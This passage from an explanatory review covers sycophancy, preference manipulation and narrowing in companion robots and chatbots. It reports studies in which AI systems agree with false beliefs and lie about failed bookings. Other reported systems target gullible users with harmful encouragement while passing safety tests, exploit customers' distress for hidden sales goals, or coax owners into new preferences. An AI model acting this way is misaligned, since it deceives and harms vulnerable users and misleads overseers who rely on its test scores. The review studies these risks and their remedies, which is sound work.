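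People reported these intentions straight after a single conversation. The largest of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) lasted three weeks. Its 1,364 participants either went without a chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging.

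By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social contacts than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This difference was small, the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, and the participants didn't spend less time with other people. The data best support the explanation that the chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends did, and took less effort than friends do.

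This would be a problem in a companion robot. The man is already lonely by Friday because his robot turned the neighbour away. If the robot also agrees with everything he says, he may find the neighbour's next visit more of an effort.

In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

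Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy and approval for the same assistants. They gave one language model three different sets of instructions and compared the results with the model's ordinary behaviour:

| Version | Correct on general knowledge, no pressure | Correct after a user repeatedly insists on a wrong answer | Accepts the user's assumptions when giving advice | Tells both sides of one quarrel that they did nothing wrong |
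|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 20% | 19% |
| Ordinary | 54% | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | 59% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | 72% | 63% |

All four versions knew about the same amount, as the first column shows. They differed in how easily they gave way.

Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The objective version also scored lower than the ordinary version for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). The honest robot in the worked example likewise gives more true replies and gets less approval.

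But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher on approval than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed so much. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval on separate sets of tasks, so their participants never had to choose between a pleasant false answer and an unwelcome true one.

### What a stored profile adds

The more a robot knows about its owner, the more it can find to agree with. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, making an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then asked five language models for advice on personal dilemmas, with either nothing else in the prompt, a student's whole conversation history, or a short profile summarising that history. A language model judged whether each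 reply suggested that the person had done anything wrong.

The profiles raised agreement by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout didn't change significantly with the profile, but became 25 per cent more agreeable with the full history. It also became 15 per cent more agreeable after an invented conversation unrelated to the student, so any long conversation may produce part of the effect. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either the profile or the history.

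These profiles resemble the written notes that robots such as Kim keep about a person, so the notes that let a robot suggest ramen may also make it less likely to tell someone that he was unfair to his daughter. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that memory doesn't always have this effect, though the study doesn't explain why that model differed.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether two of the models would slant political explanations towards a student's views. The models did so more when they had correctly inferred those views, so a more accurate user model makes this kind of sycophancy worse.

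### Warmth and false agreement

A robot can be kind to someone without agreeing with him. For example, it can say, "I can see your knee hurts this morning, but the tablet is still in the box." *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) places sycophancy at the boundary between fitting in socially and staying honest. On this view, courtesy becomes sycophancy when it changes the content of the answer.

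Several of the chatbot studies separated tone from agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions about tone, so the differences between them come from how they treated the user's views. In an experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues wrote both sycophantic and honest replies in two styles, one warm and human-like, the other neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making a sycophantic robot sound colder would therefore probably not solve the problem.

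Warmth may even help an honest robot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of the *Science* paper, found that the human-like style raised people's belief in the model's moral integrity, especially when the model wasn't sycophantic.

The low ratings for the objective assistant are harder to interpret. It was instructed to stay respectful, but Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they didn't vary tone and agreement separately. People may have disliked hearing that they were wrong, or just the way the assistant said it. The difference matters to designers because changing the assistant's tone could fix only the second problem.

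An agreeable manner can also hide disagreement. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied spoken conversations, which are closer than written ones to talking with a robot. Most of their 616 participants talked with a language model about feminism for around ten minutes, and some versions of the model had instructions to hold a particular position. Nearly all the conversations were sycophantic in that the model protected the user's self-image, for instance by softening its objections until they hardly challenged the user. People's opinions still moved towards the model's position.

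Sycophancy itself affected how people experienced the conversation, but it wasn't associated with how far opinions moved. The evidence for the second finding is weak because so few conversations were without sycophancy.

### When flattery lowers trust

Users don't always reward flattery. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half could use the standard ChatGPT, and half could use a version instructed to agree with their guesses. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it after that. Of the people given the standard version, 94 per cent used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 58 per cent of those given the sycophantic version.

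Carro told half the people in each group the correct answer after each question. Among users of the sycophantic version, self-reported trust fell significantly only for those who learned the correct answers. That fits the worked example, where honesty works better once the man discovers his mistakes. But of the 16 people who never saw the answers and followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout, 15 still said it was unreliable, most of them because it agreed with them.

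The sycophancy in this experiment was highly exaggerated, as Carro acknowledges, and a subtler version might have gone unnoticed. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, give some support to this. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either praised them or kept a neutral tone, and that either moved to their point of view or kept presenting both sides. The participants rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale:

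| | Moves to the user's view | Keeps presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Keeps a neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Trust followed the same pattern. People became suspicious when a chatbot both praised them and came round to their view, but when it came round without praise, they found it more authentic than one that stayed balanced. The differences are modest, and the topic has no single right answer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found a similar split in three samples totalling 877 people. They saw an excited manner favourably and a fawning one unfavourably, and had mixed views of uncritical agreement.

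These studies are evidence that people don't always reward sycophancy, but they don't show that a robot that learns from the man's approval will avoid it. If he dislikes compliments but likes agreement, the robot will stop complimenting him and keep agreeing with him, and he will find this form of sycophancy harder to notice.

### Evidence from robots

Researchers have only begun to study sycophancy in robots. *Robotic Sycophancy*, a 2026 scoping review (a survey of what a field has studied), covers 23 studies. It warns that robots with sycophantic language models may influence people's decisions too much and lead them to trust the robot more than they should. It also proposes what to measure and how. The review gives good reason to run experiments, but it can't show how often robots flatter their owners.

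People rated a robot called Navel lower when it had a disagreeable personality, though this may not mean that people punish a robot for disagreeing. Nardelli, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2025), in *Designing Empathetic Companions*, gave this robot, which has an expressive face, 12 different personalities. Each of 28 people had three free-form conversations with it, each lasting five minutes and with a different personality. The disagreeable versions scored lower on all four measures of trust: how capable, ethical, sincere and reliable the robot seemed. People also enjoyed them less (2.98 against 3.94 on a five-point scale).

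But the researchers used "disagreeable" as a term from personality psychology, meaning competitive, aggressive, provocative, selfish and rude. The robot could even learn to favour actions that made people angry. Unsurprisingly, people didn't trust it, and we can infer little from that about how they would treat a polite robot that points out a tablet they haven't taken. An agreeable personality, in the same sense, is cooperative and kind, which doesn't require agreeing with false statements.

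The arithmetic in the worked example applies to any robot that learns only from approval, if its owner reacts as the man does. A language model's habits will probably also carry over when it speaks through a robot, since Frantzi and colleagues found them in speech. How strongly people are affected is much less certain. Most of the evidence comes from adults typing to a chatbot, and an 88-year-old who has lived with a robot for four years may react differently.

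A robot's body could make its sycophancy more powerful. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of a robot that makes small talk while working with people, some participants felt obliged to answer it. One kept talking for nine turns despite wanting to finish the task. People who feel they owe a robot an answer may also find it harder to dismiss what it says, but this is speculation because the study didn't test agreement.

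Robots can also give in through their actions. The chatbot tests would miss this because they score only text. A robot that says "You really should do your exercises" but lets the user skip them every morning would score well on these tests.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the training by subtracting a penalty from the model's reward whenever it agrees with a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.30 would make honesty and constant agreement equally rewarding, and a larger one would make honesty more rewarding. Their formula also gives 0.30 as the penalty that returns the model to agreeing half the time, as it did before training. This minimal penalty therefore stops training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and the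 researchers worked it out in theory without training a model on it.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, did train models, using a method that doesn't need to know the correct answers:

1. The program puts a true-or-false question to the model many times, together with the user's opinion.
2. Each response gives an answer and predicts what share of the other responses will give each answer.
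3. An answer earns a reward if it is more common than the responses predicted. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share.
4. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose the user insists that a false statement is true. If 60 per cent of the responses say "false" and the group's prediction was 45 per cent, each of those responses scores ln(0.60/0.45) = 0.29. The other 40 per cent say "true", against a prediction of 55 per cent, so each scores ln(0.40/0.55) = −0.32. Fewer responses agreed with the user than predicted, so the training favours those that disagreed.

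Training reduced the share of answers that the model changed under pressure from 23 to 4 per cent, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80 to 93 per cent. Two earlier methods did about as well with less computing, but they need questions with known answers. The new method gets the model to answer as it would without pressure, so it can't correct mistakes the model would make anyway. The results are also for true-or-false questions, so they don't show how well the method would work for advice about a quarrel.

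**Scoring accuracy apart from approval.** A company that judged its robot by satisfaction alone would choose one that always agrees, which scores 0.80, over one that is always right, which scores 0.68. If it also recorded accuracy, it would see that the agreeable robot is right only 60 per cent of the time. Naveed and Fain found that the objective assistant was right 22 percentage points more often under pressure than the ordinary one, but its satisfaction rating was about 0.6 points lower, so a satisfaction score alone would hide its advantage. Keeping separate scores doesn't change the robot's behaviour by itself, because someone still has to decide how much approval to give up for accuracy.

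*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites work by Dubois and colleagues, who found that models are more sycophantic when a user makes a statement than when the user asks a question, and more sycophantic still when the user expresses a conviction. Mytsyk and colleagues report that the same group reduced sycophancy by turning the user's assertion into a neutral question, and that this worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

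*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested an instruction that included the words "Do not be sycophantic". The instruction left most of the sycophancy in place and made some models worse. Naveed and Fain's objective assistant also relied on instructions but did far better, perhaps because its instructions told it what to do, such as keep its position unless the user offered new evidence.

This could work in two steps in the man's home. When he says, "I've taken my tablet, haven't I?", one program turns this into "Has he taken today's tablet?" and answers from the robot's records, without access to his opinions or past reactions. A second program then rewords the answer in the tone he likes, but can't change its content. The first program would still need some facts about him, such as which tablets he takes, so the designer would have to store these separately from his opinions. None of these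 studies tested such a design on a robot.

A robot can often check whether a user is right before agreeing. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for a simulated household in which a user corrects the robot about where something is. The user is right half the time, so a robot does badly if it always accepts the correction or always rejects it. The program compares the expected loss from accepting the correction, rejecting it, asking the user and having the robot check for itself.

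In one case, the user corrects the program by saying that the saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. Accepting or rejecting the correction without evidence has an expected penalty of 0.50, compared with 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking. The program therefore opens the cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the correction. In 340 new situations, a version that also used knowledge of where objects usually are made the right judgement on 98.8 per cent of corrections. Checking every time would have been right in all of them, but it took more effort.

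The man's robot could look in the tablet box in the same way, but it has no way to check whether he was unfair to his daughter, and the chatbots readily sided with users in quarrels like this. The simulation also had no human participants and gave the program each claim in a standard form, whereas a real robot would first have to work out which tablet the man meant.

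## How a robot can change what a person wants

A robot that learns from approval can raise its score by serving a person's wishes better or by making the person easier to please. The second is preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the system serving them. For example, if a robot gets its owner to prefer sitting in an armchair to climbing the stairs, it changes the standard he judges it by. His praise is then sincere, and the robot may never have told him anything false. Wrongly agreeing that he has taken his tablet is different, because it doesn't change what he wants.

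### A worked example

The man with the bad knee already enjoys being let off his exercises. Suppose the robot lives instead with a retired teacher who values hers. When it prompts her to exercise, she gives the day an average approval of 0.6. The robot could instead spend a day coaxing her to rest by offering a film, bringing a blanket and remarking on how hard she has been working. She finds this annoying and gives the day 0.2. If this works, though, she prefers resting from the next day on and gives each day of rest 1.0.

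| Days | Total approval if it prompts her | Total approval if it coaxes her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 9.2 |

Coaxing earns more approval over any period longer than two days, so a robot that maximises approval over ten days will coax her. It will do this even if nobody gives it the goal of changing her preferences, because its actions affect them just as they affect the position of the blanket.

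If the teacher scored the same ten days by her original preferences, she would give each later day of rest 0.1, and coaxing would earn only 0.2 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.1. The robot never receives that score because she no longer has those preferences from the second day on.

Changing someone's mind about exercise in one day is unrealistic. If it took five days at 0.2 each, coaxing would pull ahead only after ten days, which is still soon for a robot that may stay in a home for years.

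### From changed behaviour to changed preferences

The example assumes that coaxing can change what the teacher wants. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that robots that adapt to people are likely to have this effect. Their argument has five steps:

1. A social robot learns a person's preferences by watching or asking.
2. It adapts its behaviour to those preferences.
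3. The adapted behaviour changes what the person does.
4. What people do shapes what they come to prefer.
5. So a robot that learns a person's preferences is likely to change them too.

They add that a robot could push people towards preferences that make them more predictable, since predictable people are easier to serve.

The first two steps describe how personalised robots work. The third is often plausible, because the man will probably exercise less if the robot stops prompting him. The fourth step is the weak one. Franklin and Ashton base it on an article by Dan Ariely and Michael Norton about how actions create preferences, and conclude that any change in behaviour caused by a robot produces new preferences. That is too strong, since someone who takes the stairs because the lift is broken may still prefer the lift.

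*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises the psychological research on how choosing changes preferences. After choosing between two things, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. But later studies found that this happens mostly when the original preference is weak or uncertain. So the teacher, who has exercised for decades, should be harder to shift than someone who has never thought much about exercise. Many of an owner's preferences about the robot itself will be weak at first, because few people have lived with one.

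In one pilot study, a robot changed what people did but apparently not what they thought. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025), 12 people talked to a Pepper robot that used a language model. Each person divided 100 Swiss francs among three invented charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of ingredients among five food groups. After each decision, Pepper argued for the option that had received the least, and the person could ask questions before deciding again.

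People complied in 22 of 36 attempts: nine of twelve for food, seven for lessons and six for charities. One participant complied all three times and later said that Pepper hadn't been persuasive at all. Yet questionnaires from before and after the session detected no change in people's broader attitudes to these topics.

Nobody in the study decided a second time without hearing from Pepper, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. Pepper also asked for small changes, such as ten francs, which people may have made out of politeness. The study involved 12 people for about an hour each, so it could easily have missed a modest change in attitude. Its results give some reason to doubt that compliance changes preferences straight away, but they can't rule out a change over months.

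A robot can also shift preferences by changing what a person is able to do. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out that people tend to prefer activities they find easy, and that their surroundings influence what they want. As the man's knee stiffens from skipped sessions, he likes exercise less. If the robot also puts the exercise mat in a cupboard, resting becomes the easier option. For a physiotherapy robot, this explanation is more convincing than the claim that every action creates a preference.

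### A model of changing preferences

In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores everything the robot does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a set of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. Applied to the teacher, it has five parts:

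- the state of the world, such as how fit she is and whether the mat is out;
- her state of mind, which covers anything that affects her judgements, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences;
- the actions open to the robot;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next state of mind after an action;
- a reward function for each state of mind.

The same day of rest can now score 0.1 or 1.0, depending on the teacher's state of mind. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. The model can represent both scores, but it gives no way to decide which is right.

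In the model, the robot influences the user if her preferences develop differently from how they would have if the robot had done nothing. There is an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best has this effect. The influence can be good or bad.

In the paper's example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. His ratings total 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so the system gains from influencing him if the interaction lasts at least three steps.

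Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two possible states of mind and no way back to the first. If the person's long-run average approval is higher after the change than it could be without it, a robot that looks far enough ahead will cause the change. If the teacher gives the day of coaxing a score of *c*, coaxing gives the higher total once the number of days exceeds (1 − *c*) / 0.4. That threshold is two days if *c* is 0.2, and ten if she hated the coaxing and gave it −3. The more she dislikes the coaxing, the further ahead the robot must look before it chooses to coax her, but no finite amount of dislike will deter a robot that looks far enough.

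The same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome. Suppose a man likes his armchair. He gives the robot 0.6 for each day it leaves him there, 0.2 for a day it coaxes him to exercise, and 1.0 for each day after he has come to enjoy exercise. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story behind one of their examples while keeping its mathematical structure. A robot that sees only the scores can't tell good influence from bad, so someone has to make that judgement.

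### How far ahead the robot looks

The robot gains from coaxing the teacher only after two days, so one remedy would be to make it plan just one day ahead. The period over which a robot adds up its reward is its planning horizon. Carroll and colleagues found that shortening it can help in two ways. It rules out slow forms of influence, because a robot that plans for a day can't learn a strategy that takes a week. It also leaves the robot less time to recover the reward it gives up while influencing someone.

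But a system with a short horizon also ignores harm that comes later. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets readers to click and then disappoints them. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can learn that it makes readers lose trust and click less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

A robot that lets a man with a bad knee skip his exercises gets his praise today, much as clickbait gets a click. He may be furious in winter when he still can't climb the stairs, but a robot that plans only one day ahead won't take that into account. By letting his knee stiffen, the robot can also change what he wants without planning to.

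It can be hard to tell whether a system has a short horizon. Suppose a company tests two versions of its robot, neither of which plans beyond a day, and keeps the one that gets more approval over three months. If one version happens to coax people into resting, and this raises their approval over those months, the company may select it for the long-term effect that the short horizon was supposed to prevent.

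### Eight definitions of alignment

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it acts as people want it to. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define this when people's wants change:

| Definition | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It rewards coaxing the teacher, 9.2 against 6.0 |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back | Her earlier preferences count for nothing |
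| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can prevent a genuine change of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as they would have developed without the robot | The robot can't help her improve on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the robot leaves the development of her preferences unchanged | It may leave the robot almost nothing to do |
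| Myopic reward | The person's now, about the next step only | It allows clickbait and makes the robot less capable |
| Privileged reward | A single set of preferences that someone considers correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | It may allow only doing nothing |

They place TAMER, the method behind Nexi's training, under real-time reward. They liken the usual way of training language models on human feedback to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it.

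Initial reward favours prompting the teacher (6.0) over coaxing her (1.1), but this depends on when the robot learns her preferences. If it learned them a week after someone else had coaxed her into resting, it would keep her resting, and coax her back if she ever recovered her love of exercise. Serving a person's initial preferences can also turn them against those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

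ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no help from the robot, in every state of mind they could reach. Among the policies that pass this test, it rejects any policy if another would be rated higher in one state of mind and no lower in the rest. Suppose the original teacher would rate a day without the robot 0.4, and the teacher who prefers rest would rate it 0.5. The original teacher would rate prompting 0.6, but the other would rate it only, say, 0.3, so prompting fails. Coaxing fails because the original teacher would rate it far below 0.4 a day. If these are the only options, the robot must do nothing, even though the teacher as she is now would like a prompt.

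Carroll and colleagues built these examples to show that each definition can fail, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it would. They also assume that the robot knows what the person wants and how that will change, but a real robot has to guess both. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and relatives with changing preferences even without a theory of how to do it.

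### Penalties and limits on preference shift

Another remedy is to subtract points when the robot changes what a person wants. In 2022, Carroll and other colleagues proposed estimating and penalising the shifts in preferences that recommender systems cause. In the teacher's case, coaxing is ahead by 3.2 points after ten days and by 11.2 after thirty, so a one-time penalty would eventually be too small. A penalty of 0.4 for each day she remains changed would be enough, because each day of rest would then earn 0.6, the same as a prompted day, and the robot would never make up the points it lost while coaxing her.

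To apply the penalty, the robot has to estimate what she would have wanted without a robot. Her interest in exercise might have faded anyway. The maker could compare her with similar people who don't have a robot, or switch hers off for a few weeks, but both comparisons are rough. The penalty would also make a robot less likely to help the man in the armchair come to enjoy exercise.

Kanwal and Tran object to ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and they propose limiting how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. They add that the system should avoid setting the person's momentary wants against their goals, identity and values, and that the person, looking back at the end, should endorse what happened. Kanwal and Tran express these conditions as formulas but leave others to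 decide how much shift or conflict to tolerate.

The last condition wouldn't protect the teacher, because by the end she prefers resting and so endorses what the robot did. A limit on the speed of change would stop a robot from changing her preference in one day, but not over a year. The condition about goals and identity is more useful. If she still thinks of herself as an active person and wants to go walking with her friends, her new liking for rest conflicts with both.

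People can also resist by using a system less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models someone who opposes a proposal and keeps receiving articles in favour of it. His opinion drifts towards the articles, but drifts back if he gradually uses the system less. This result depends on the assumption that he has an innate opinion to return to. If the man with the bad knee put his robot away for a month, he might recover his wish to exercise, but his knee would still be stiff.

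### Manipulation learned from user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration that a chatbot trained on people's approval can learn to manipulate them. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

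Within a few rounds it had learned harmful habits in each of four situations:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool failed. The chatbot learned to pretend that it had made the booking, or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel at all.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
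- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The advice situation is the closest to coaxing the teacher, because the chatbot changed what users did and got better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic, since the simulated users always enjoyed the harmful choice. In the therapy and politics situations, the chatbot exploited what users already wanted and didn't have to change their preferences.

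In another version of the therapy situation, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. It scored about the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

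If a company trains all its robots on praise from all its customers, the average customer could get good advice while a few get dangerous advice. A robot that learns from only one owner has a different problem. If that owner is vulnerable, there is no feedback from other customers to correct the robot's behaviour.

The remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training data, up to 75 per cent of the data in each round, but this did little to reduce the harm in the therapy situation. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was. They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking situation this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

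A short horizon didn't prevent the problem either, since these conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, they saw no clear increase in harm, possibly because their training method was unstable over longer conversations.

The users in the study were simulated, and the researchers wrote instructions that made them reward bad behaviour, so the study can't show how common such people are. It does provide evidence that training can lead a model to identify and exploit such people if they exist. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which models trained on ratings misled human evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct.

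Later studies have tested newer models and real people, but in most of them someone wrote the goal into the model's instructions. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer assistants in 540 everyday situations with scripted customers. In one situation, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, a model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, the model used her lack of money as a reason to take it.

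Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the option that their instructions favoured, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1 per cent of replies. The nine open-source models did not target customers for having nobody to talk to. The study shows that many models will exploit a weakness to pursue a hidden goal, but it doesn't test whether they learn to do so from users' approval.

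People may not notice when a robot changes what they want. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on a language model had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If one in five people would otherwise have chosen the worse option, a fivefold rise in the odds would mean that more than half chose it.

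*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. According to Jiang and colleagues, the experiments had 10,101 participants and showed that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict how well it manipulates people. A company that only counts such tactics could therefore overlook a model that uses few of them but often succeeds.

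A user model can also make a system more persuasive. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes an online experiment in which 113 people discussed fitness, food and investments with a chatbot. People followed its recommendations more closely when it had information about them, including their tendency to conform and their earlier conversations. None of these later experiments followed people for weeks while a system learned from their approval, as a home robot would.

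### What a robot's body adds

Franklin and Ashton argue that robots can influence people more than apps or screens, because people respond to a physical robot as a social presence. They cite experiments in which people followed a robot's health instructions more than a tablet's, and in which people changed their answers to match those of a group of robots. The second experiment shows that robots can create social pressure, but not that they create more than characters on a screen would.

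Andriella and colleagues report more mixed evidence. They cite a review of 65 studies by Deng and colleagues, which found that people perceive physical robots more favourably than virtual ones and sometimes perform tasks better with them. Yet one study found no significant difference in how much people trusted a robot and its virtual counterpart, and another found none between a robot and a smart speaker. In a study of children playing games, a physical body had no significant effect on how attractive or involving the children found the character, and they enjoyed the physical version more only when it also gestured.

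Two of these null results have qualifications that matter for home robots. In the study with the virtual counterpart, people trusted the robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. In the smart speaker study, people were more willing to keep using the robot than the speaker after it had made mistakes. An owner who keeps using a robot despite its mistakes gives it more time to influence him, even if he trusts it no more than a speaker at first.

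The pilot study with Pepper can't show how much the robot's body contributed, because nobody received the same arguments from a chatbot. Some participants liked the robot's gestures, but it misheard all or part of 39 per cent of the things people said to it. All 12 participants thought it would be more persuasive if it knew more about them.

These studies mostly measured trust, enjoyment or compliance, so they give little direct evidence about lasting changes in preference. But a robot's body lets it change its owner's surroundings, which a chatbot on a phone can't do by itself. For example, it can put a blanket over someone's knees or leave their walking shoes by the door. Andriella and colleagues also warn that people may question a robot least when it acts as a therapist, tutor or carer, the roles in which they are most vulnerable to its influence.

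### When coaching becomes manipulation

Changing what someone wants isn't always wrong, since teachers and physiotherapists do it as part of their job. Some laws ban the worst kinds of manipulation, but designers also need a way to judge ordinary cases. Andriella and colleagues define manipulation as exploiting a person's thinking or feelings in ways that mainly serve the system or its designers, rather than the person's reflective interests. They suggest that influence can be acceptable if it serves the person's own goals, is transparent, and leaves room for informed refusal.

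On Sunday evening, the man with the bad knee asked his robot to keep urging him to exercise, even when he was rude to it. Here are some things it might do on Tuesday morning when he refuses:

| What the robot does | How it compares with the standard |
|---|---|
| Reminds him of Sunday's request and suggests ten minutes | This serves his goal openly, and he can still refuse |
| Tells him that it will be sad if he doesn't exercise | The goal is his, but the robot exploits his feelings |
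| Falsely tells him that the physiotherapist will drop him as a patient | He can't make an informed decision |
| Urges him to buy an exercise course because its maker earns a commission, and hides this | It uses his goal to serve the company's |

The first is coaching and the last is manipulation. The second is harder to classify because he asked for pressure. Franklin and colleagues distinguish between people's preferences about what they want, such as wishing they liked exercise, and their preferences about how their preferences change. The man may want to become someone who enjoys exercise but not want a machine to make him feel guilty until he does. His request on Sunday didn't cover this, so the robot should have asked which kinds of pressure he would accept.

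Many people would probably refuse to let a robot influence them through guilt. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024), in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, surveyed 80 smartphone users and studied 11 of them more closely. Participants disliked systems that played on their emotions, nagged them, mothered them or were passive-aggressive. They were mostly reacting to phone notifications, and someone who has asked a robot to push him may be more tolerant. But Alberts and colleagues point out that even a well-meant reminder to eat healthily can shame people or undermine their sense of autonomy.

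The man must also be able to withdraw his request. If he says on Tuesday that he doesn't feel like it, the robot can remind him that he expected to feel this way. If he says on several calm evenings that he no longer cares about the stairs, the robot should stop. In less clear cases, it has to judge whether he has changed his mind or is just having a bad morning. Franklin and colleagues warn against always favouring what a person wants when calm, because some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. They add that a weak wish about what to want shouldn't automatically override a strong immediate preference.

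A robot may also manipulate someone without anyone intending it. The company behind the teacher's robot might only have wanted satisfied customers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own objectives gradually become its users' preferences. The teacher sincerely asks for rest, the robot provides it, and its records show only that she got what she wanted.

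Measures of engagement, such as how long or how often people use a robot, can reward it for changing what they want. Andriella and colleagues argue that a system that maximises engagement, acceptance or adoption maximises the outcomes through which manipulation works. In therapy, for example, a robot could keep a patient engaged by avoiding the difficult exercises he needs. The teacher's daily approval rises from 0.6 to 1.0, which looks like an improvement on a customer satisfaction chart. To find out whether it is an improvement, the company would have to compare the robot's effects with goals she set before the robot had much chance to change them.

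## How adaptation narrows a person's world and hardens their biases

Even if a robot doesn't change what a person wants, it can reduce the range of things he comes across. For the man with the bad knee, this could happen in three ways:

- The robot offers less variety. It reads him only news about the failings of a party he dislikes.
- Its user model stops changing. He struggled with an exercise on the stairs in the first week, so the robot keeps him on seated exercises and never finds out that he has recovered.
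- It confirms his prejudices. He is short with some visitors, so the robot treats them coldly too, and he never gets to know them.

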